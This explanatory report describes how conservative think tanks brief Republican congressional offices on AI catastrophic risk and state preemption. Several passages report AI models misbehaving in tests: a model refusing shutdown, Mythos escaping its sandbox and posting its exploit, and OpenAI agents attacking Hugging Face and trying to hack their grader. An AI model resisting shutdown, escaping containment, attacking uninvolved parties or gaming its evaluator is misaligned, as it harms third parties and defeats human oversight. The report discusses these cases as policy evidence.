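# How Right-of-Center Think Tanks Frame AI Risk for Republican Offices in Congress

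## The organizations and how they brief Republican offices

Right-of-center think tanks are nonprofits that produce policy research and recommendations for a conservative or libertarian audience. Tax law bars most of them from campaigning for candidates and limits how much they may lobby. Republican members of Congress and their aides are among the readers they most want to reach. In the past few years, the larger think tanks have hired people to write about artificial intelligence. Those writers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, whether states should regulate it, and what is needed to compete with China.

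Congress has plenty of use for this material, since members had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places nearly all elected Republicans in a broadly pro-business middle camp with low conviction and little information about AI. Their offices are therefore open to framing, meaning the choice of which problem, cause and remedy to put first when describing an issue.

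### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control, through misuse or its own behavior. One example would be a model that helped an amateur make a biological weapon. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. If Congress passed an exclusive national rule on chatbots for minors, a stricter Utah law on the same point would lose its force. Supporters of preemption complain of a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws that apply to one product. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that more than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025.

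A moratorium is a temporary ban on states making or enforcing AI laws, with or without a federal standard to replace them. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which combines a moratorium with a federal standard. It would stop states from enacting new AI regulations for three years and require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year.

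Export controls are federal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, especially to China. For example, Nvidia might need a Commerce Department license to ship its best chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, and the department could refuse.

### The main organizations

The Heritage Foundation, founded in 1973, is probably the best known of the group, lately for Project 2025, its policy plan for a second Trump term. Its AI work is done by its Center for Technology and the Human Person. On March 10 the Heritage Foundation (2026) announced Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, as a visiting fellow at the center, and on June 1 it named Bret Swanson the center's director. Ball has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures.

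The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) opened in 1938 to spread public understanding of "free, competitive enterprise", according to founding language quoted in HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*. It has 101 to 250 staff and says in Devex's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)* that it takes no institutional positions, so its scholars can contradict one another. Shane Tews, who hosts AEI's podcast *Explain to Shane*, regularly comments on technology for the institute.

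Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded the R Street Institute on June 1, 2012. It now has more than 70 staff, and *About R Street* gives its mission as "free markets and limited, effective government". Adam Thierer has written much of its AI work.

The Abundance Institute started in Salt Lake City in 2024 and lists between 11 and 50 employees. Its founder, Chris Koopman, previously helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* puts the team at 12 and gives AI and energy as its first subjects. In it, Koopman says he works for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, runs the institute's AI policy.

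American Compass, with a team of 13, is about the same size but has a very different outlook. Oren Cass, a former adviser to Mitt Romney, founded it in 2020. Its *2025 Annual Report* quotes a description of the group as the institutional home of conservative economic populism in Washington. *Our Mission* says the group aims to turn politics away from "growth for its own sake" and toward family, community and industry. Brad Littlejohn, a program director there, also advises the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative AI policy group. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened the American Compass gala in June 2026 with remarks on the AI age.

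Former officials of the first Trump administration set up the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) in 2021. Its senior fellow for AI, Joel Thayer, wrote in an August position paper that AI builders owe users an "affirmative duty" of moral care and that policy must protect the family (Thayer (2026)). The Institute for Family Studies approaches AI through its research on marriage and child-rearing. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) dates from 2014 and describes its politics as one "of builders, hackers, and founders" in a job notice, *Research Fellow, Cybersecurity & AI Policy*. Samuel Hammond leads its AI team. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists projects available with the team, including designing a system of independent auditors for AI companies and limiting concentrations of power.

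The Cato Institute is the senior libertarian think tank, and the Hudson Institute is a foreign-policy think tank that is hawkish on China. Americans for Prosperity is an advocacy organization in the industrialist Charles Koch's network. Unlike the others, it exists mainly to lobby and mobilize voters, so its statements on AI are closer to campaign material than to research.

### Three groups, and the people who fit none of them

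The organizations fall roughly into three groups. R Street, Abundance, Cato and Americans for Prosperity are free-market groups that want few rules written specifically for AI. American Compass, the Institute for Family Studies and AFPI are national-conservative groups that accept state action on behalf of families, workers or the nation. Hudson and the China specialists at AEI focus on security and judge AI policy largely by how it affects the rivalry with Beijing.

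These groupings are least reliable on chip sales to China. Some AI enthusiasts favor the sales, including David Sacks, until recently the White House AI czar, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. But The American Conservative found that AEI and Hudson, both friendly to AI in general, oppose them. (AEI takes no positions, so its opposition here means what its China scholars write.) FAI does not fit any one group either. The magazine attributes much of its influence to its ability to talk to skeptics, enthusiasts and the undecided middle while holding an optimistic view of the technology itself.

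Heritage's position on AI is the hardest to place. Before Swanson arrived, Wesley Hodges, the acting director of its technology center, attacked Meta over its chatbots on a Heritage podcast, and Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism interpreted the clip as a sudden conversion to AI regulation. In June, Heritage published *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards 2026), which counsels against acting first and asking questions later. The paper treats state AI laws as a threat to American competitiveness and a "pause" on AI as incompatible with staying ahead of adversaries, but it ranks harm to children as the most worrisome danger. A disclaimer on the cover separates the paper from the foundation's own views, so it does not formally bind Heritage. A Republican aide who asks what Heritage thinks about AI could get a different answer depending on which staff member responds.

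Some people also hold several affiliations. The American Compass advisory board includes Emma Waters of Heritage, Ruy Teixeira of AEI, Hammond of FAI, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Thayer of AFPI, who is listed under another affiliation.

Some on the right would group the factions differently. An opponent of rapid AI development told The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that Heritage founded, that three wings of the Trump coalition, together more than 80 percent of the base, oppose the "tech accelerationist crowd" and a small libertarian contingent. The figure comes from someone with a stake in the dispute, but it suggests why a group's standing with Republican voters can differ from its standing with Republican committees.

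### Committees and their chairs

Committees decide the fate of most AI bills, and the chair has the most power there. The chair decides which subjects get a hearing and when, chooses most of the witnesses, and schedules the markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the floor. (A majority witness is one chosen by the party that controls the committee; the minority usually gets one of its own.) The chair's staff also write much of the text that members debate. A think tank therefore gains more influence over a bill by persuading the chair's counsel than by persuading a dozen rank-and-file members.

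| Committee | AI matters it handles |
|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Consumer technology, technical standards, federal preemption |
| Senate Judiciary | Liability, copyright, crime, harms to children |
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection, privacy, telecommunications, energy supply, federal preemption |
| House Judiciary | Copyright, antitrust, courts |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Investigations, the government's own use of AI |
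| House Science, Space, and Technology | Research funding, standards, testing of models |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export controls |
| House Select Committee on China | Investigations and reports; it cannot send bills to the floor |

The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. The House Oversight Committee can examine almost any subject. One of its subcommittees held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives and academics. According to an article posted by Rep. Min's office, members discussed topics ranging from military use of AI models to the models' energy use.

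A committee chair can still propose more than his colleagues will accept. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, was the first to propose the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. He quickly won support from the leaders of both chambers and the White House, but his Republican colleagues balked. "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've," Guthrie said afterward, in remarks collected by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Guthrie's staff have since taken a slower approach to privacy legislation, trying to build agreement among the committee's Republicans as they draft it.

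Because Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, they will take over as committee chairs in January, and Republicans on those committees will pick the minority's witness instead of the majority's. Republicans will keep one large advantage. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), written for Cato ten days after the vote, points out that the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, can still veto any AI bill.

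### How the material reaches an office

The standard product is a short paper. Heritage's June paper, a "Backgrounder", takes 20 minutes to read and opens with three takeaways for readers with less time. AFPI's August paper has the same layout. Because these papers are public, they are the best evidence of what a group argues, but they are rather poor evidence of whether aides read them.

Op-eds reach congressional staff through outlets they already read. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet with a large readership on Capitol Hill, started a debate series among conservative institutions, which put a dispute between think tanks before the people both sides were trying to brief. Thayer contributed *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), which attacks the libertarian "do nothing" position and draws on AI companies' own warnings about their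 products.

Coalition letters rely on the number of signers for their influence. During the 2025 moratorium fight, 130 organizations warned in a letter that the compromise text could still doom state child-safety laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated that text with Senate Commerce chairman Ted Cruz, abandoned it soon afterward. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the letter prompted her reversal. The timing fits, but Blackburn had pressed for children's online safety laws for years and may have needed little persuading. More recently, over 60 Trump allies joined an appeal on AI policy, which The American Conservative treated as part of a backlash against the administration's approach.

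Testimony leaves the fullest record because committees publish witnesses' statements and biographies. Chilson's biography, *About Neil* (2025), is on file from a House Oversight hearing on April 1, 2025. It lists an earlier post at Stand Together, the Koch network's philanthropic arm. Hearing records would show how often Republican committees call on each think tank.

Most contact probably happens out of public view. AEI's president, Robert Doar, told supporters that in 2024 its scholars testified to Congress 68 times and held 410 "meetings or briefings", about six for each time they testified. Those figures cover every subject AEI works on, and some of the meetings may not have involved Congress.

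Public event pages offer a partial record of some private briefings. On January 21, 2026, the Abundance Institute hosted a lunch in the Capitol Visitor Center with Chilson and the founders of four small AI companies. The invitation on Luma, *Lessons from AI Builders in the States*, already gave the conclusion that a "growing patchwork" of state laws burdens startups and "a clear national framework is essential". The event page lists 127 attendees but doesn't show how many worked for Congress. The defense-minded Lexington Institute advertised a three-hour Capitol Hill conference of ten-minute speeches for July 24 in *Lexington’s July 24 Capitol Hill Conference on AI, Cyber, & Tech Policy*. No rule requires the hosts of such events to report who came or what the speakers told them.

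House members and aides must, however, report trips that outside groups pay for, and a 2007 ethics law requires the reports to go online, as the Office of the Clerk's *What are Gift Travel Filings?* explains. These reports include details of Heritage's conference for rising Republican congressional staff on March 12 and 13, 2026, at a golf resort in Cambridge, Maryland. The Heritage Foundation's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) puts the cost at about $334 a person. The invitation list has more than a hundred names, including aides to the Foreign Affairs, Science and China committees. The agenda covers immigration, foreign policy, family, the economy and messaging, but has no session on AI, although Congress was fighting over state AI laws at the time.

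Companies use the same method. In May 2026 a tech-industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides from both parties to Austin for three days with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI. The Obernolte–Trahan draft came out four days after they returned. Shaw stresses the timing, but the draft is 269 pages, too long to have been written in four days. The trip shows who had access to the drafters late in the process, but it cannot show where the draft's moratorium came from.

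Fellowships give think tanks more time with staff than any lunch does. In the summer of 2026, the R Street Institute ran its second AI course for House and Senate policy staff, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. It met near the Capitol on six Thursday evenings, with drinks first and an off-the-record discussion after. The fellowship advertises a "market-oriented lens", and one evening covered state, federal and international regulation. Cato also has a congressional fellowship program.

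The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) runs the eight-week *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, which includes a weekend retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend that congressional staff must clear with their ethics office. Each fellow writes a two-page policy memo or does a similar project. FAI publishes its fellows' names, which makes the fellowship the best documented of the private channels. Of the 38 people listed, 15 have a job in Congress beside their name, though some of the titles may be jobs they took later. Three of the 15 are on the Senate Commerce Committee staff, including its general counsel, and others work for House Energy and Commerce or for senators as far apart on AI as Josh Hawley and Cynthia Lummis. Staff from Heritage, AEI, AFPI and Hudson took the same course, so FAI is teaching rival think tanks as well as congressional staff. FAI has renamed the program the *Super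 Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for winter 2027, with speakers from Palantir and the National Security Council.

The Horizon Institute places fellows inside congressional offices, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay their salaries. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats. Horizon is not a conservative group and is linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Heritage has also recruited Horizon fellows, even though Swanson and Richards describe effective altruists in the June paper as mostly "secular doomers".

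Finally, people change jobs and take their views with them. Mark DiPlacido had worked at Heritage and on Capitol Hill before he joined American Compass as a policy adviser, according to *Announcing new hires and initiatives to expand Compass's reach and impact*. Aubrey Wilson, who now works on how Congress uses AI, was deputy staff director of the House Administration Committee, as Torres (2026) notes in *Congressional Use of Artificial Intelligence (with Aubrey Wilson)*. Wilson has also served on R Street's governance team, according to a second AEI introduction. FAI's team lists "rapid placement" of center-right AI talent as part of its work. Biographies and staff directories record these moves, but not what a former think-tank analyst then tells a chairman in private.

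## What their papers say about catastrophic risk

Almost none of these organizations has an official position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so the views in their papers belong to individual authors. Much of their writing concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it.

The authors mostly agree that the government should not halt AI development, but they disagree about how real the danger is and what it should do short of a halt.

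### Heritage's map of the debate

Heritage discusses catastrophic risk most fully in a June 2026 backgrounder by Bret Swanson and Jay Richards. They think the left-right divide explains little about people's views on AI, so they sort those views by three other questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | One camp | The opposing camp | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big is the change? | "Deflationists" see small, overhyped advances | "Inflationists" see a revolution | Expect a transformation but discount the hype |
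| Is it good? | Transhumanists want technology to make people immortal | Neo-Luddites think nearly all new technology does harm | Reject both; technology should serve human dignity |
| How dangerous is it? | Effective altruists, or "secular doomers", want aggressive intervention, even joint governance with China | Accelerationists think the benefits vastly outweigh the risks | Balanced safeguards under American control |

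The paper's map is reasonable, and it concedes that people across the political spectrum worry about safety, but it describes those people less carefully. It lists "sentient killer robots" among the things effective altruists fear, though the standard argument about loss of control requires only a capable machine with the wrong goal, not one with feelings. It also says that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt" under President Biden, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during his presidency.

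Swanson and Richards also fault the accelerationists, for dismissing concerns about privacy and pornography. They recommend "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards", a phrase that rules out global governance but leaves nearly everything else open. A senator could cite it to support either mandatory testing of frontier models or passing no new law.

Five weeks later, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) wrote more bluntly that "safety-ists" overestimate AI's harmful capabilities and underestimate its benefits. He also suspects their motives, and thinks Anthropic and its allies may want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect one or two leading firms from newcomers. He calls a partnership between government and "Big AI" in the name of safety "the ultimate threat".

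His remedy is competition, with good AI countering bad. In his best example, from the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-source Chinese model, to repel the attack. The example shows that defenders benefit from capable models they can run themselves, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack.

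In February, Heritage had published a quite different argument in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* (Upadhyaya 2026). Kriti Upadhyaya, a visiting fellow for India policy, argues that frontier AI becomes more like nuclear technology than a smartphone app once it crosses certain capability thresholds. Upadhyaya wants the United States and India to define those thresholds together. Systems above them would face rigorous safety testing and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and governments would limit the systems' use in especially sensitive areas. The article cites Elon Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe and former Google chief Eric Schmidt's view that low-probability, high-impact risks justify state oversight.

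Upadhyaya agrees with Swanson that nobody should try to stop AI, since adversaries will not slow down, and ranks job losses as a more immediate danger than superintelligence (AI that outperforms people across mental tasks). But Upadhyaya wants governments to act early, "while leverage still exists", whereas Swanson and Richards warn against acting before the questions are answered. Upadhyaya's February article probably deserves less weight as a guide to Heritage's thinking, because Upadhyaya works on Asia and wrote it for *The National Interest* ahead of a summit in New Delhi, while Swanson directs the center that does Heritage's AI work.

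Heritage named Dean Ball a visiting fellow in March. He says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but he and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart in the Biden administration, wrote a *New York Times* op-ed calling for guardrails, especially against catastrophic risk. Some of his former allies then denounced him on X as a turncoat, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*.

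### The case against precaution

The free-market groups start from a general rule about new technology, which Adam Thierer of R Street calls permissionless innovation and has defended for more than a decade. People may build and sell new things without first getting permission, and the law deals with harms as they appear. The precautionary approach instead holds a technology back until its developers can show that it is safe. Supporters of permissionless innovation argue that regulators cannot foresee which uses will be valuable, so an early rule blocks benefits that nobody will ever know they lost.

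Thierer addressed catastrophic AI risk in a 2023 study for R Street, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics*. He argued that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that a pause in AI development would be largely futile because many countries would never agree to one. He preferred continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, along with international accords against some malicious uses.

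The study is now mostly of historical interest, because the models of 2023 could barely act on their own. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with its conclusion for that year. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" then, because researchers could have learned little from such weak models about controlling stronger ones. He disagrees with the free-market groups about whether a pause still makes little sense in 2026.

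Their general rule of dealing with harms as they appear works when a society can survive the first few and learn from them, so its weak point is irreversible harm. Thierer has long accepted an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who fear loss of control object to the first two conditions, because by the time a harm meets them it may be too late to prevent. Much of the disagreement over precaution is about how likely a disaster must be before the exception applies, and neither side has a good way to measure that likelihood.

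The Abundance Institute has treated public fear as a problem in itself. Its older paper *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* draws on episodes such as a 2022 headline calling AI art an "Ethical and Copyright Nightmare", New York City's decision to block ChatGPT in schools, and a reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. "Technopanic" means alarm about a new technology out of proportion to its harms. None of those episodes endangered anyone's life, so they are weak evidence for or against catastrophic risk.

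The institute's Neil Chilson approaches catastrophic risk through open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In written testimony for a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on June 30, Chilson (2026) cited reports that Chinese open-source models were closing the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. He also cited his own earlier comment to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models", the government's term for models powerful enough to pose serious security risks. Catastrophic risk is hardest to reconcile with openness for these models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, nobody can recall them.

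At AEI, James Pethokoukis has written the most against the safety movement, much of it in his pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!* In July, he criticized AI 2040, a scenario about superintelligence. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, said that the scenario's economic argument "isn't great" even for a reader who accepts its technological argument, and that this made him wonder about the policies the scenario helps to drive. The criticism may be right, but a forecaster who is wrong about economic growth can still be right that people will lose control of the machines.

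In August he accused the "AI safety establishment" of appointing itself gatekeeper. He added in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026) that ordinary Americans who oppose a new data center mostly object to the power, land and water it uses. He allowed that they might also have a vague underlying fear of machines "slipping the leash".

### Writers who accept the danger

Joel Thayer of AFPI makes the most direct case on the right that AI systems can escape control. His May essay for the Washington Examiner gives two examples. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 refused to shut down when ordered to. Anthropic's model Mythos got out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it, and then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to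 do. (One sentence of the essay calls Anthropic "Petitioner", which suggests that Thayer adapted the passage from a legal brief.)

Both examples come from tests that researchers designed to find bad behavior. They are good evidence that models can behave this way, but they don't reliably indicate how often models would do so in ordinary use.

Thayer's remedies don't match his examples very well. In May he asked for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer 2026), AFPI's August paper, lists guardrails such as age verification, parental oversight of AI companions, antitrust enforcement, restrictions on AI from adversary countries and non-discrimination rules for large models. None of these would have prevented Mythos from escaping its sandbox. Thayer uses catastrophic risk mainly to show that AI companies need rules, but the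 rules he proposes address other problems, especially harm to children and the power of large firms.

American Compass does not appear to have a written position on catastrophic risk, so an office that wants a national-conservative view of loss of control will need to look to someone like Thayer.

Cato engages with catastrophic risk more than its libertarian reputation suggests. In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause development. He cited loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as a Stanford team's creation of new viruses with AI's help. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño 2026) examined each example separately.

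Londoño blames the Anthropic and Meta cases on testers who mistakenly left models connected to the internet during exercises meant to run offline. Anthropic's model mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. He finds the OpenAI case harder to dismiss because the model pursued its instructions in ways its evaluators had not foreseen, using weaknesses they had thought it could not exploit. Londoño concludes that people should take loss of control seriously, "especially at the testing stages", and build better test environments.

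Londoño thinks a pause would mainly hurt defenders. Attackers can make up for a weaker model by putting more people to work, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. The Stanford viruses kill bacteria that have evolved resistance to a natural virus, and he counts them as a medical advance. He is right about those viruses, but the worry about misuse is that someone could use the same design skills against a different target.

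Londoño's article is the most useful of the free-market pieces because he argues from the facts of each incident. But his account of the Anthropic and Meta cases is less reassuring than he intends, because companies will keep making setup mistakes, and with stronger models. His reading of the OpenAI case is also out of date. He wrote on August 13, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation on August 26. Amodei, who links to that investigation, describes something worse than following instructions too literally: a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them.

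Kevin Frazier (2026) took a milder version of the same position for Cato in February. In *The AI Future*, he asked readers to resist both doom and hype and to govern AI step by step.

AEI has its own doubters. In 2026 it convened a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of social conservatives, who modeled it on George W. Bush's bioethics council. The members said in their founding document that they would set aside practical issues, including the tradeoff between speed and safety, and ask what AI means for human purpose. The magazine Compact found it easy to see how their arguments could support a ban on superintelligence, since the members treat ordinary people's gut reactions as a worthy starting point for ethics. The council itself endorses no particular regulation.

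### The September 2026 dispute

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and the disagreement spread well beyond policy circles. His first reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

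His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

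Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training. Most of the think-tank papers from earlier in the year argue against a full pause, so they don't fully address his proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly echoed him, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

President Trump replied on Monday, September 14, with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or global warming. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and accused opponents of AI and data centers of a "SICK conspiracy". The same day, he phoned in to a live interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience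 that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley had already questioned the motives behind warnings about AI. David Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

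Trump and Swanson both distrust Anthropic's motives, but their explanations conflict, so a Republican office can't easily use both in the same speech. Swanson thinks AI companies may want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump asked why they would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

AEI's writers answered in several directions within two weeks. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the middle of September, the condition for pausing or pacing is reciprocal restraint by China. That is much closer to Amodei than to Trump. On September 15 AEI had also published a commentary under the title *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work.)

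Pethokoukis followed on September 21 with *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), which attacked calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He wrote that such calls were "inevitable" because people of every political color dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. (The abundance movement is a loose campaign to build more housing, energy and infrastructure, and is separate from the Abundance Institute.) That may well describe some supporters of a ban, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous. In October, in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), he added that AI doomers had "borrowed their script" from Frank Herbert's science fiction, and recommended Isaac Asimov's story of patience through crisis as the better guide.

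His colleague Bronwyn Howell wrote in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (September 25, 2026) that AI leaders should "look within for solutions" and stop passing the problem to politicians.

Cato returned to the subject in November, when Schlott (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* that history is a helpful guide and that technology has made lives better. Unlike the word "hoax," Schlott's title grants that the fear is understandable. Heritage does not appear to have published a reply to Amodei's essay, although Swanson's July article had already rejected most of its premises.

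The dispute was most awkward for AFPI. In May, Thayer had quoted Amodei's warnings as evidence that AI needs rules. By September, President Trump, whose former officials founded AFPI, was calling those warnings a hoax.

Amodei maintained his position in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them.

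### Were past panics wrong?

Schlott, Pethokoukis and the Abundance Institute all argue that people have often predicted a new technology would ruin society, and society has usually ended up richer. Londoño's 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, adds that no lawmaker thirty years ago expected the internet to produce online shopping on today's scale or a mass of small web businesses, so strict early rules could have prevented both.

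The record is a fair reason to distrust a new alarm, particularly a vague one, but how strong a reason depends on which technologies are comparable to AI. Schlott's argument works best if AI resembles the internet. Upadhyaya compares frontier AI to nuclear technology, where governments acted before seeing how the market would develop.

The summer's incidents at least partly support the second comparison. No earlier consumer technology broke out of a laboratory and attacked another company on its own initiative. The damage was small, and the botnet Amodei describes is a forecast. But this alarm, unlike most of the scares on the Abundance Institute's list, is based on documented behavior.

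Some conservatives also dispute the favorable account of the internet era. Swanson and Richards write that the internet "sometimes deranged our children", and Thayer thinks slow regulation of social media led to nearly irreversible harm. A Republican who accepts their account cannot also cite the last thirty years as proof that worries about technology are unfounded.

### Does existing law suffice?

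Londoño argued most clearly, in a May op-ed, that the government already has the tools it needs. Some Trump officials, alarmed by what Mythos and a rival OpenAI model could do in cyberattacks, wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Londoño conceded that such models could let an amateur launch a large attack, but he saw no need to add a licensing system. He pointed to the voluntary guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before launch under voluntary agreements with most frontier companies.

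In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published on December 4, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. A regulator that knows hospitals, for example, may be better placed than an AI agency to judge a diagnostic tool.

That works for AI already in use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital or bank had bought them, so a sector regulator would have had nothing to regulate. A check just before launch also comes too late if the danger arises during testing. The federal computer-crime statute mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Hugging Face could presumably sue for negligence. The threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but it works less well for a disaster that would cost more than any company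 could pay.

Howell's September advice also has a legal problem, because companies that "look within" and decide together to slow down may break the law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company can still slow down alone if it is willing to let the others pass it.

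None of this proves that the country needs a licensing system. Londoño makes a good objection that rigid rules become outdated, and embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes would be a much lighter requirement. But after the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to argue that current law already covers loss of control.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Nearly every opponent of a pause makes this argument, and it is the strongest of the three. Swanson wrote in July that two Chinese open-source models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, nearly matched the best American ones at lower cost. In June the White House had blocked Anthropic's model Fable because of its cyber capabilities. He wrote that a month later, Chinese models that anyone could download may have come close to the same capabilities. If he is right, the restriction delayed access to those capabilities only briefly.

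The usual reply is that a lead over China is worth less if American developers cannot control their models. An American model that escaped would do damage whether or not a Chinese model was six months behind it. When OpenAI's agents escaped, the first large company they attacked was Hugging Face, a business partner of much of the American AI industry.

A second reply, made in AEI's September commentary, is that restraint could be mutual. There is little evidence of this so far. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangers national security, but he was worried about foreign powers and singled out American models for their hacking abilities. He also called AI "the main battleground" of global technological competition. RTL Today quoted him in the same report as Trump, who made much the same point from the American side.

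The argument is persuasive against an American halt with nothing in return from Beijing, which Sanders appeared to want, but much less persuasive against testing. Outside evaluators can work in American labs without Chinese cooperation, and their tests might cause delays of weeks rather than years. Upadhyaya accepts all of Swanson's premises about competition and adversaries and still wants mandatory tests above a capability threshold.

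## What their papers, letters and polls say about state AI laws

Most of the remedies these groups propose, including Upadhyaya's mandatory tests, would need a law. The groups divide more clearly over whether Congress or the states should write such laws than over catastrophic risk. The free-market groups want Congress to take much of the power to regulate AI away from the states. Social conservatives have mostly resisted, because states were acting on chatbots and child safety faster than Congress was. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the two sides have argued since then about what, if anything, should replace the moratorium.

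A federal law can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states add to it. Tech trade groups want a single national rulebook, but in late November 2026 Congress was weighing a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The free-market case

Adam Thierer of R Street has made the most detailed argument for preemption. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He added that the bills define terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that many differ even in how they define artificial intelligence.

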